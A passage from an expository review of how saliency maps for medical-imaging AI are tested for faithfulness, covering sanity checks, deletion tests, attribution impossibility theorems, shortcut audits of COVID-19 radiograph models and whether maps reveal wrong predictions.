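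To measure the change, they used Spearman's rank correlation, among other measures. It ranks the $n$ pixels of each map from highest to lowest and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and no pixels tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and close to 0 if the maps are unrelated.

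A viewer can miss a large change in a map. The class activation map for the four-cell network in the first section had the values 11, 2, −1 and 0. Suppose randomization changes the weights from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1. The values become −11, −2, 1 and 0, so their order reverses and $\rho$ is −1. But if the software colors each cell by its absolute value, as some displays do, the two maps look identical.

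When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients on a photograph of a bird, they could still make out the bird in the map after randomizing several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. With a black baseline, the method multiplies the accumulated gradients by the image itself, so the bird is visible whatever the gradients are.

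Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backprop computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

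A network with a single layer of filters helps explain the resemblance. The gradient at a pixel depends on which filter outputs around it are positive. The pattern of positive outputs is the same throughout a uniform area but differs at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. On a chest radiograph, the edges include the ribs, the heart border and the outline of a mass, so a map of them would look anatomically sensible to a radiologist.

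The team also shuffled the labels among the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses has learned nothing general about disease, so its maps should look different. This test takes more computation because it requires another full training run.

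A saliency method must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that its maps reflect what the model used. If a programming error flipped every Grad-CAM map from left to right, the flipped maps would change with the weights exactly as much as the correct ones, so they would pass while highlighting the wrong lung. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to reject methods, not to certify them.

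### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels matter to the score. The tester removes the pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence in the class after each step. (Confidence here means the score itself, not its distance from the threshold.) If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve. With confidence $p_k$ after step $k$ of $K$ equal steps, it is

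$$\text{AUCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A lower area under the curve is better for deletion. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better.

We can delete a cell in the four-cell network by setting both of its channels to zero. The table compares deleting cells in the order of the class activation map with deleting them in the opposite order.

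| Cells deleted | Score, strongest first | Score, weakest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Area under the curve | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Deleting only the strongest cell brings the score below the threshold of 0.5. The score rises slightly at the end of the second column because the last cell counted against a nodule.

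This example is easier than any real case because the score depends on a simple sum over the cells. On a real image, the tester has to replace the pixels they remove with something else. As with occlusion, the model's confidence may then fall because of the replacement rather than what it covers.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and they ran the tests on 116 scans. They replaced patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but excludes the patch from the transformer's attention calculations. The table gives the deletion areas for three methods and for patches deleted in random order. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by an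 average gradient.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches were filled with black, deleting patches at random reduced the model's confidence almost as fast as following the best map. The black value was far outside the range of intensities in the scans, and it apparently disrupted the model wherever it was placed. A tester who used only black patches would conclude that HiResCAM was no better than chance, although attention masking shows that it has a clear advantage.

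Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. This seems slightly overstated for the best methods, since Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second in every column, with gaps between them within the margin of error. The bigger problem is that a bad replacement can hide the difference between a faithful map and no map.

Attention masking only works for transformers. For a convolutional network such as DenseNet-121, the tester has to replace the removed pixels with something. A generative model can fill in realistic tissue, but then the result depends on what it generates. Another approach is to delete the highlighted pixels from the training images and retrain the network, so that it has been trained on images with missing pixels. Poolpol and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of this type, in which several methods did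 little better than a random ranking. However, retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use features that the original did not.

The second pitfall in the breast MRI study is that deletion favors methods such as Grad-CAM, which make a separate map for each class, over attention rollout, which makes one map for all classes. This happens because deletion tracks the confidence in one class. To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413 and not far from the 0.512 of random deletion.

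Grad-CAM's good result came mostly from information about the class, not from a better way of tracing the calculation. That matters to a researcher choosing between tracing methods, but the class-specific map is still the right one for a radiologist who wants to know why the model called a lesion malignant.

The maps' appearance did not reliably predict their test results. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, yet their deletion areas over the whole test set ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. The model's accuracy of only 57% limits the study. The team rightly argues that a map should be faithful even to a weak model, but the methods might rank differently on a stronger one.

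Deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* used both to test eleven methods. For one network on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). On breast ultrasound images, with the same network design, it had the worst insertion score (0.474) and the best deletion score (0.411). A vendor who accurately reported only one score could make the same method look either best or worst. A useful report gives both scores, what replaced the deleted pixels, and the result of deleting pixels at random.

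### Repeatability and reproducibility

Suppose a vendor retrains its pneumonia model on the same data, and the new version is as accurate as the old one but its saliency maps highlight different areas. A radiologist would reasonably wonder which version's maps to believe.

Arun and colleagues (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) tested whether maps from eight saliency methods reflect what the model used. They used 10,675 radiographs for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. For repeatability, they trained the same network design twice from different random starting points and compared the maps. For reproducibility, they compared maps from two designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. They also tested localization and ran the weight randomization test.

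Their measure of similarity was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. In its standard form, for two maps $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a map's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1, and Arun and colleagues required an SSIM above 0.5.

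The table shows the datasets on which each method passed. To pass on localization, a method had to beat a fixed template made by averaging all the experts' outlines or boxes. XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of pixels.

| Method | Localization | Weight randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
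| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backprop | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

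Every method failed at least one criterion on each dataset. For pneumothorax, repeatability scores ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two networks trained on experts' outlines agreed with each other far more closely, with a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.976.

XRAI located disease best, but it failed the weight randomization test on both datasets. The model's weights still had some effect on its maps, because maps from the trained network located disease significantly better than maps from the randomized one. The SSIM comparison wasn't sensitive enough to detect that effect.

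Guided Backprop passed weight randomization in Arun and colleagues' study, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, which used different criteria. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomizing the weights changed a map at least as much as switching to another patient's film. Chest radiographs look much alike, so maps of different patients may too, which would make this standard easy to meet. A claim that a method "passed the sanity checks" therefore means little unless it includes the measure and the cut-off.

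A map can be faithful even if its repeatability is low. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features, one using the edge of the collapsed lung and the other the chest drain, and faithful maps of them should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. A map can also be repeatable without being faithful, because an edge detector gives the same output for every network. SSIM probably also favors smooth patches over the scattered dots of pixel-level methods, since dots that shift slightly no longer overlap.

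The test is still useful to a hospital. If the patches move whenever the vendor retrains the model, radiologists can't carry over what they have learned about reading them.

### Prediction-saliency correlation

Another way to test a map is to change the image slightly. If the score changes, the map should change with it, and if the score stays the same, so should the map. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, combined these requirements in a measure called prediction-saliency correlation. In general form, a coefficient of this kind is

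$$r = \text{corr}\big(\,|p(\tilde{x}_i)-p(x_i)|,\ d(S(\tilde{x}_i),S(x_i))\,\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $\tilde{x}_i$ is its altered copy, $p$ is the model's score, $S$ is the map, and $d$ measures how different two maps are. A value of 1 would mean that the map changes in proportion to the score.

One study evaluated seven saliency methods on 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MRI images. It measured sensitivity, or whether the map changes when the model's output changes, and robustness, or whether the map stays stable when the output does. On the radiographs, the highest correlation was 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness, and the confidence interval for the robustness result reached zero.

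They also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internal design. Some alterations to the radiographs reduced the prototype's area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without changing the saliency map, so a radiologist would have seen the usual map beside a less reliable score. The alterations were also hard to see, and two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of radiographs correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

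Rescaling a saliency map for display can hide a change in the score. If every activation in the four-cell network shrinks to a quarter of its value, the score drops from 0.88 to 0.44 and the flag disappears, but the rescaled map looks exactly the same. The prototype's maps may have failed for a different reason, but a vendor can easily check for this one.

These figures don't show how often maps and scores fail to change together in practice. Zhang and colleagues designed subtle alterations to reveal this weakness, using the models' own parameters for the locally trained models. Scanner noise and blur aren't designed to do that. The coefficient also ignores where the map changes, so a map that moved to a random place whenever the score changed could still do well.

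### Planted lesions and the FDA researchers' framework

Simulated images avoid disagreement between experts about where a lesion is, because the tester chooses its location. *Evaluating Explainability* used a detector called Faster R-CNN and 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion of 5 mm radius.

The FDA researchers compared two kinds of map. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures the effect on the output. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps without measuring that effect. Ablation CAM matched the planted lesions much better. When the researchers masked the area it highlighted most strongly, the detector's accuracy fell. Masking the area that Eigen CAM highlighted left accuracy largely intact, which suggests that the detector wasn't relying on that area.

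Simulation also lets testers compare the same breast with and without a lesion, which is impossible with real patients. If adding the lesion raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, the lesion, or something the simulation added with it, must have caused the increase. A faithful map should therefore change where the image changed. A stricter test would add a shortcut, such as a small square, to every positive training image. The tester would confirm that removing the square changes the score, then check whether the map highlights the square.

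The case study is a demonstration on a small set of simulated images. Its model was a detector, so the results may not carry over to classifiers.

The mammograms illustrate a broader framework with four criteria, which the researchers apply in a fixed order:

1. **Consistency**: similar images should give similar maps. The researchers varied the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images, and the maps changed noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable.
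2. **Plausibility**: the map should match the known lesion or the experts' marks.
3. **Fidelity**: this is their word for faithfulness, and weight randomization and deletion belong here.
4. **Usefulness**: the map should help clinicians do the task better or faster, which only a study with clinicians can show.

Testing in this order saves money, because a map that fails on stored images never reaches the expensive reader study. But a map that correctly exposes a shortcut, such as the patient's name, fails on plausibility, so a team that follows the order strictly would discard it before testing fidelity. Although the framework is meant for clinicians, who have little use for such a map, anyone who audits a model should test fidelity regardless of whether the map looks plausible.

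The fidelity criterion also needs a clearer definition. In one of the paper's examples, masking the highlighted area left the prediction unchanged but changed the map a lot, and the researchers interpret this as a sign of higher fidelity. By Zhang and colleagues' standard of robustness, a map fails if it changes when the prediction doesn't.

The most practical part of the framework is a scorecard that developers could supply with a product. A descriptive section lists the method and software version, the intended user and task, the model, the known failure cases and how the developer validated the maps. A quantitative section gives results on the four criteria. The scorecard has no pass marks, so developers must set and justify thresholds for each application. A buyer should ask who chose the thresholds and whether they did so before seeing the results.

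The framework is research, not FDA guidance. The paper carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the agency's views or policy, so a completed scorecard doesn't mean the FDA has accepted the map.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't, in general, answer a question that people often use them for. One of their examples is whether a model uses a watermark on a radiograph to predict disease. A user might conclude that the model ignores the watermark if the map's values there are near zero.

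The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, so its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and for the baseline.
- The method is *linear*, so if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have on its own.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.
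- The user wants to know what happens when a feature changes within some range around its present value, and the baseline extends outside that range.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. For such methods, any rule that decides from the map alone whether the model depends on the watermark satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of correctly identifying a model that depends on the watermark, and specificity is the chance of correctly identifying one that doesn't, each for the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the map can guarantee a better combination.

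Integrated gradients can mislead a user who wants to know how small changes to an image affect the model's score, because the map depends on the model's behavior all the way from the baseline to the image. Suppose the input is a single pixel with brightness 0.8 and the baseline is black, at 0. The pixel's value in the map is then the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. If the score rises by 1 between brightness 0.2 and 0.4 and is flat elsewhere, the pixel gets a value of 1, although making it slightly darker or brighter changes nothing. Another model might have the same score at 0 and at 0.8 but climb steeply around 0.8. The pixel then gets a value of 0, although a slight change in brightness would change the score a great deal.

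For an image with only one pixel, the map correctly predicts what happens if that pixel turns black, but even this prediction can be wrong when there are several pixels. In the earlier example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the input of 3 a value of zero. But setting that input to zero lowers the result from 1 to 0.

The theorem is about the worst case, so maps of trained networks may still be informative, but a user can't rule out the worst case from the map alone. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments, training ten networks for each dataset. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, and so were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. The experiments treated individual pixels as features, whereas a radiologist cares about regions. However, the paper also extends the theorem to groups of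 features.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients when the changes are very small, because a gradient measures the effect of such changes. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values no longer add up to a fixed total after it discards the negative ones. That doesn't make Grad-CAM reliable, and the experiments didn't include it.

According to the theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), standard attributions fail even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, as neighboring pixels on a radiograph are. The paper proposes assigning importance to groups of features, using a network designed for the purpose.

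Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to define what one wants to know and test the model for it. In their experiments, they checked whether a network depended on a feature by running it on 20 copies of the example, each with a different value of that feature. Integrated gradients takes at least as many computations. A hospital that suspects its model relies on a side marker could erase the marker from 200 films, run the model again and count how many flags disappear. The erased patch must look natural, for the same reasons as in a deletion test.

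The hospital has to suspect a marker before it can erase it and test the model again. A saliency map can help even if it doesn't prove that the model used the marker, because a highlighted patch that keeps appearing in the corner of the film suggests what to erase.

### What passing the tests permits

Suppose a vendor shows that randomizing the model's weights changes its nodule maps, that the maps stay stable when the exposure varies slightly, and that deleting the highlighted area lowers the score much faster than deleting random areas of the same size. A hospital can then treat the maps as evidence of what the model's score depends on. If the maps highlight the side marker in 30 of 200 flagged films, the hospital has good reason to erase the marker from those films and rerun the model. If the flags disappear, it has good reason to stop relying on such flags until the vendor fixes the model.

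A vendor's test results for one model version, finding or kind of image don't automatically apply to another, so a retrained model needs new tests. In Arun and colleagues' study, plain gradients passed the weight randomization test for pneumonia but failed it for pneumothorax, even with the same network design.

Most of these results are also averages, and a method that is faithful on average may not be faithful on the film a radiologist is reading. Software could test each map when displaying it by covering the highlighted area, running the model once more, and reporting how far the score falls. A large fall would show that the area mattered, provided that covering other areas of the same size had much less effect. A small fall would be harder to interpret, because a second nodule might be keeping the score high.

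Even a faithful map doesn't show whether the model's finding is correct. If the network misclassifies two crossing ribs as a nodule, the map highlights the crossing, and the score drops sharply when that area is covered, just as it would for a real nodule.

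## Whether a map can reveal that a prediction is wrong

A hospital can study a model's saliency maps before installing it, to find out whether the model relies on something other than disease. A radiologist can also use a map while reading a film, to decide whether to believe the model's flag, but her task is harder because she has only one map and no time for experiments. The hospital can compute hundreds of maps and run experiments, so a misleading map does little harm as long as the hospital tests whatever the map suggests.

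### Auditing a model over many images

In 2020, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt and audited such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The positive training images were 408 radiographs from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the label.

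The first sign of a problem was that the models lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then computed saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers. On other films they highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

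To check whether the markers affected the prediction, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and the positive film's fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's log odds as much as the markers did, and only four raised the negative film's log odds more. In another test, moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57.

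The team also looked for possible shortcuts by training a generative network to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs, as it should, but also the side markers and the image borders. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, because chance variation in training can make models behave differently.

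A test at another hospital can't replace this kind of audit. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

Plausible maps can't replace experiments. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux describe a model whose maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but their experiments showed that the dataset had biased the model.

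### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps help when the user does not know what the shortcut might be. They planted shortcuts in radiographs of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The hand model had to estimate the child's stage of development, and every training image from the pre-puberty group had the same one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

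They confirmed that the model relied on the shortcut by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other groups. The model counted as relying on the shortcut if its prediction switched to pre-puberty for more than 85% of these images. A normal model's prediction had to switch less than 10% of the time.

The team compared maps using the structural similarity index, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results on hand radiographs for two of their four methods.

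| Maps compared | Integrated gradients, tag | Guided Backprop, tag | Integrated gradients, blur | Guided Backprop, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map and an ideal map marking only the shortcut | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, on images without the shortcut | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, on images with the shortcut | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

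A user who suspected the tag and chose images containing it would see it highlighted. Blur was much harder to detect, even for a user who knew about it.

The second row simulates an auditor who has only images without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to it. This is clear for Guided Backprop, whose maps looked much the same for both models. The integrated gradients maps did differ between the models, with a similarity of only 0.35. But the auditor has no normal model for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a sound model's maps. She would have no reason to connect an odd-looking map with a tag that isn't in the image.

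Maps can also raise false alarms. The normal model did not rely on the tag, but when the team gave it tagged hand radiographs, its maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag, depending on the method. A highlighted marker alone therefore can't justify rejecting a model.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Participants who saw no explanation gave the shortcut models a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave them a median of 3, whether or not they were warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models.

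Only one group rejected the shortcut models, with a median of 2. These participants had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user names. Radiologists might do better on radiographs than these participants did on pictures of dogs, since radiologists know what belongs on a radiograph.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting shortcuts the user doesn't know about. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on that task. Such a score can show that the explanations contain a clue to the shortcut, but a person might still overlook it.

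The COVID-19 audit succeeded under favorable conditions. The side markers were visible, had a definite place on the film, and appeared in the films that the team examined. The team computed the maps for COVID-19, the label that the markers predicted. The poor results in Valencia had also given the team a reason to look for shortcuts, and they could test each suspected shortcut by changing the image.

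If any of these conditions is missing, an audit with maps can easily fail. Suppose a shortcut appears in 5% of flagged films. An auditor who looks at 20 maps has a 36% chance of seeing none of those films. With 100 maps, the chance falls below 1%.

Looking at more maps doesn't help if the shortcut has no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. These differences affect the whole image, so a map has no particular place to highlight. The researchers detected them with networks they call shortcut detectives, each of which responds to one property, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, models trained on that dataset can use the same property. Three datasets assembled by medical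 professionals showed no such differences.

### Warning about a single flag

Few studies have tested whether a map can warn a reader about one patient's result at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Chapagai and colleagues did so in a preprint. They trained their DenseNet-121 and vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, which comes from the NIH Clinical Center. They then tested both models on 21,834 other radiographs from that hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of a radiograph and a finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

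The team summarized each map by its *anatomical enrichment*, which measures how strongly the map is concentrated on the chest. Software outlined a region $R$ containing the lungs and heart. If $\Omega$ is the whole image and $L(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

$E$ is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers 55% of the image and contains 88% of the map's value, $E$ is 1.6. An evenly colored map has an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

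Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps of false positives are less concentrated than maps of true positives.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence makes it easier to detect wrong decisions at new hospitals.

The results for the first hypothesis were mixed. DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital might use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but the shifts don't show whether the model's decisions have become less reliable.

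The second hypothesis matters most to a radiologist. The table shows how well enrichment and confidence separated correct flags from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Hospital | DenseNet-121, enrichment | DenseNet-121, confidence | Transformer, enrichment | Transformer, confidence |
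|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Enrichment performed close to chance except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where confidence still did better. Enrichment was even weaker within single findings. Among combinations of finding and hospital with enough flags, it beat chance in 3 of 20 for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. Confidence beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

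Even a weak signal could be useful if it added something to confidence, as the third hypothesis proposes. The team built an error detector from the model's confidence and how closely its scores for the film and its mirror image agreed. They calibrated versions with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied them to the other half and to the new hospitals. Adding enrichment changed the AUROC for flags by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any hospital.

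Confidence is also a modest guide to which predictions are wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment. Discarding the less confident half would remove more than 400 false flags but also about 170 correct ones, so confidence is better suited to choosing which flags to check more closely than to deleting them.

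### Why wrong flags have good maps

A confident false positive, such as flagging two crossing ribs as a nodule, requires strong evidence for the finding, and the network usually gets that evidence from the chest. The typical enrichment of DenseNet-121's flags was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three hospitals, for both correct and wrong flags. Since the map only distributes the evidence for the score across the image, it can't show that this evidence came from a rib.

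Maps can also fail to reveal wrong predictions in other kinds of imaging. In *Artificial intelligence to improve polyp detection and screening time*, which used video from a swallowed camera, almost all false positives contained a rounded area that was hard to tell from a polyp without the surrounding frames. *ReLaX* (2021) describes earlier work on retinal scans in which maps for wrong predictions still highlighted the correct area.

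Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined a more specific error, in which the film shows a real abnormality but the model gives it the wrong name. They computed 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks on radiographs from VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese dataset that also supplied the Hanoi films. For these errors, the maps concentrated on the areas radiologists had boxed as abnormal 9.8% more than expected by chance. A reader who took this overlap as support for the label would be misled.

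The overlap was also low for correct predictions, where no network's maps had more than 15.3% of their value inside the boxes. Zain and colleagues found that in 51.4% of one network's misses, the map had highlighted the missed finding.

The study has several weaknesses. It used a single dataset with coarse bounding boxes, and its rule for choosing maps excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. One of the three networks, a DenseNet-121, narrowly failed the weight randomization test. Still, the main result agrees with that of Chapagai and colleagues, who measured the maps differently and used mostly different explanation methods.

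### A relation that reversed between hospitals

Enrichment gave some information about whether DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi were right, but using it made the error detector worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong than other flags with similar confidence, so the calibration gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, and applying the NIH weight there lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal between the two sites, so Grad-CAM wasn't the cause.

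The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose maps for cardiomegaly are always more concentrated than maps for infiltration, a hazy opacity in the lung, and that concentration is unrelated to correctness within each finding. At one hospital, 30 of 100 cardiomegaly flags and 50 of 100 infiltration flags are correct, so flags with more concentrated maps are more often wrong and enrichment has an AUROC of 0.40. At another hospital with the same maps, 70 of 100 cardiomegaly flags and 30 of 100 infiltration flags are correct, and the AUROC is 0.70.

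Other differences between the datasets may have contributed. The Hanoi films all came from adults and used one X-ray beam direction, while the NIH films used two. The NIH labels are also less reliable, because software extracted them from radiology reports. If a report omitted a nodule, a correct flag would count as a false positive, and its map would look like that of a true positive.

Recalibrating the detector with Hanoi labels gave enrichment a positive weight but raised the AUROC for flags by only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero. A vendor that validates its maps at one hospital therefore can't assume that the same rule for reading them will work at another.

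### Missed findings

The maps were more informative about findings that DenseNet-121 had failed to flag. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than findings that were truly absent. Map concentration distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.65 at the NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.78 in Hanoi. Often, the evidence for a missed finding was strong but its score was just below the threshold.

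Confidence already captures most of this, since a near miss is close to the threshold by definition. With the detector calibrated at the NIH, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.008. The gains were larger after recalibration with local labels. At Stanford they were 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi the gain was 0.024 for DenseNet-121. These gains are the study's best evidence that a map can help detect errors, although the team added this analysis after the planned tests.

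A hospital with enough labeled cases to recalibrate the detector could instead use them to adjust the thresholds, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. DenseNet-121 detected 42% of edema cases at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still gave films with edema higher scores than most other films. The main fault was the threshold, and lowering it would recover many of the missed cases without any map.

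### What a radiologist might see in the map

A radiologist judges a map by what is under the highlighted patch, not by how much of the map lies within the chest. She knows, for example, that an effusion usually collects at the lung base. She would also notice at once if the patch were over the wrong lung, even though it would have the same enrichment as a patch over the correct one. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one summary of the map and had no human readers, so their results don't rule out that radiologists would detect errors that enrichment misses.

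Few errors seem to be obvious from the map alone, at least for DenseNet-121. At least 47% of its flags were wrong, but fewer than 3% of all its flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread of color would be. Rejecting the flags with those maps would remove at most about 6% of the false positives, even if all of them were wrong. To detect the rest, the radiologist would have to judge patches that lie mostly in the chest.

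Some researchers report that clinicians can tell from a map that a prediction is wrong. *TrustNet*, which presents a model for detecting strokes on CT, claims that maps of false positives highlight unimportant regions that clinicians recognize as normal. The claim is based on six images. *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* shows maps from a model for detecting bleeding in the brain, and suggests that they help identify what the model misread. But the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong when they interpreted the maps. In some of the examples, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a bleed.

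In a clinician review of 100 maps for *PulmoX-Net*, 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly. All 100 predictions were correct, so the review doesn't show whether maps of wrong predictions would have looked any worse. The reviewers also noted visible attention to artifacts in 9% of the maps, so a reader who rejected every such prediction would have rejected nine correct ones.

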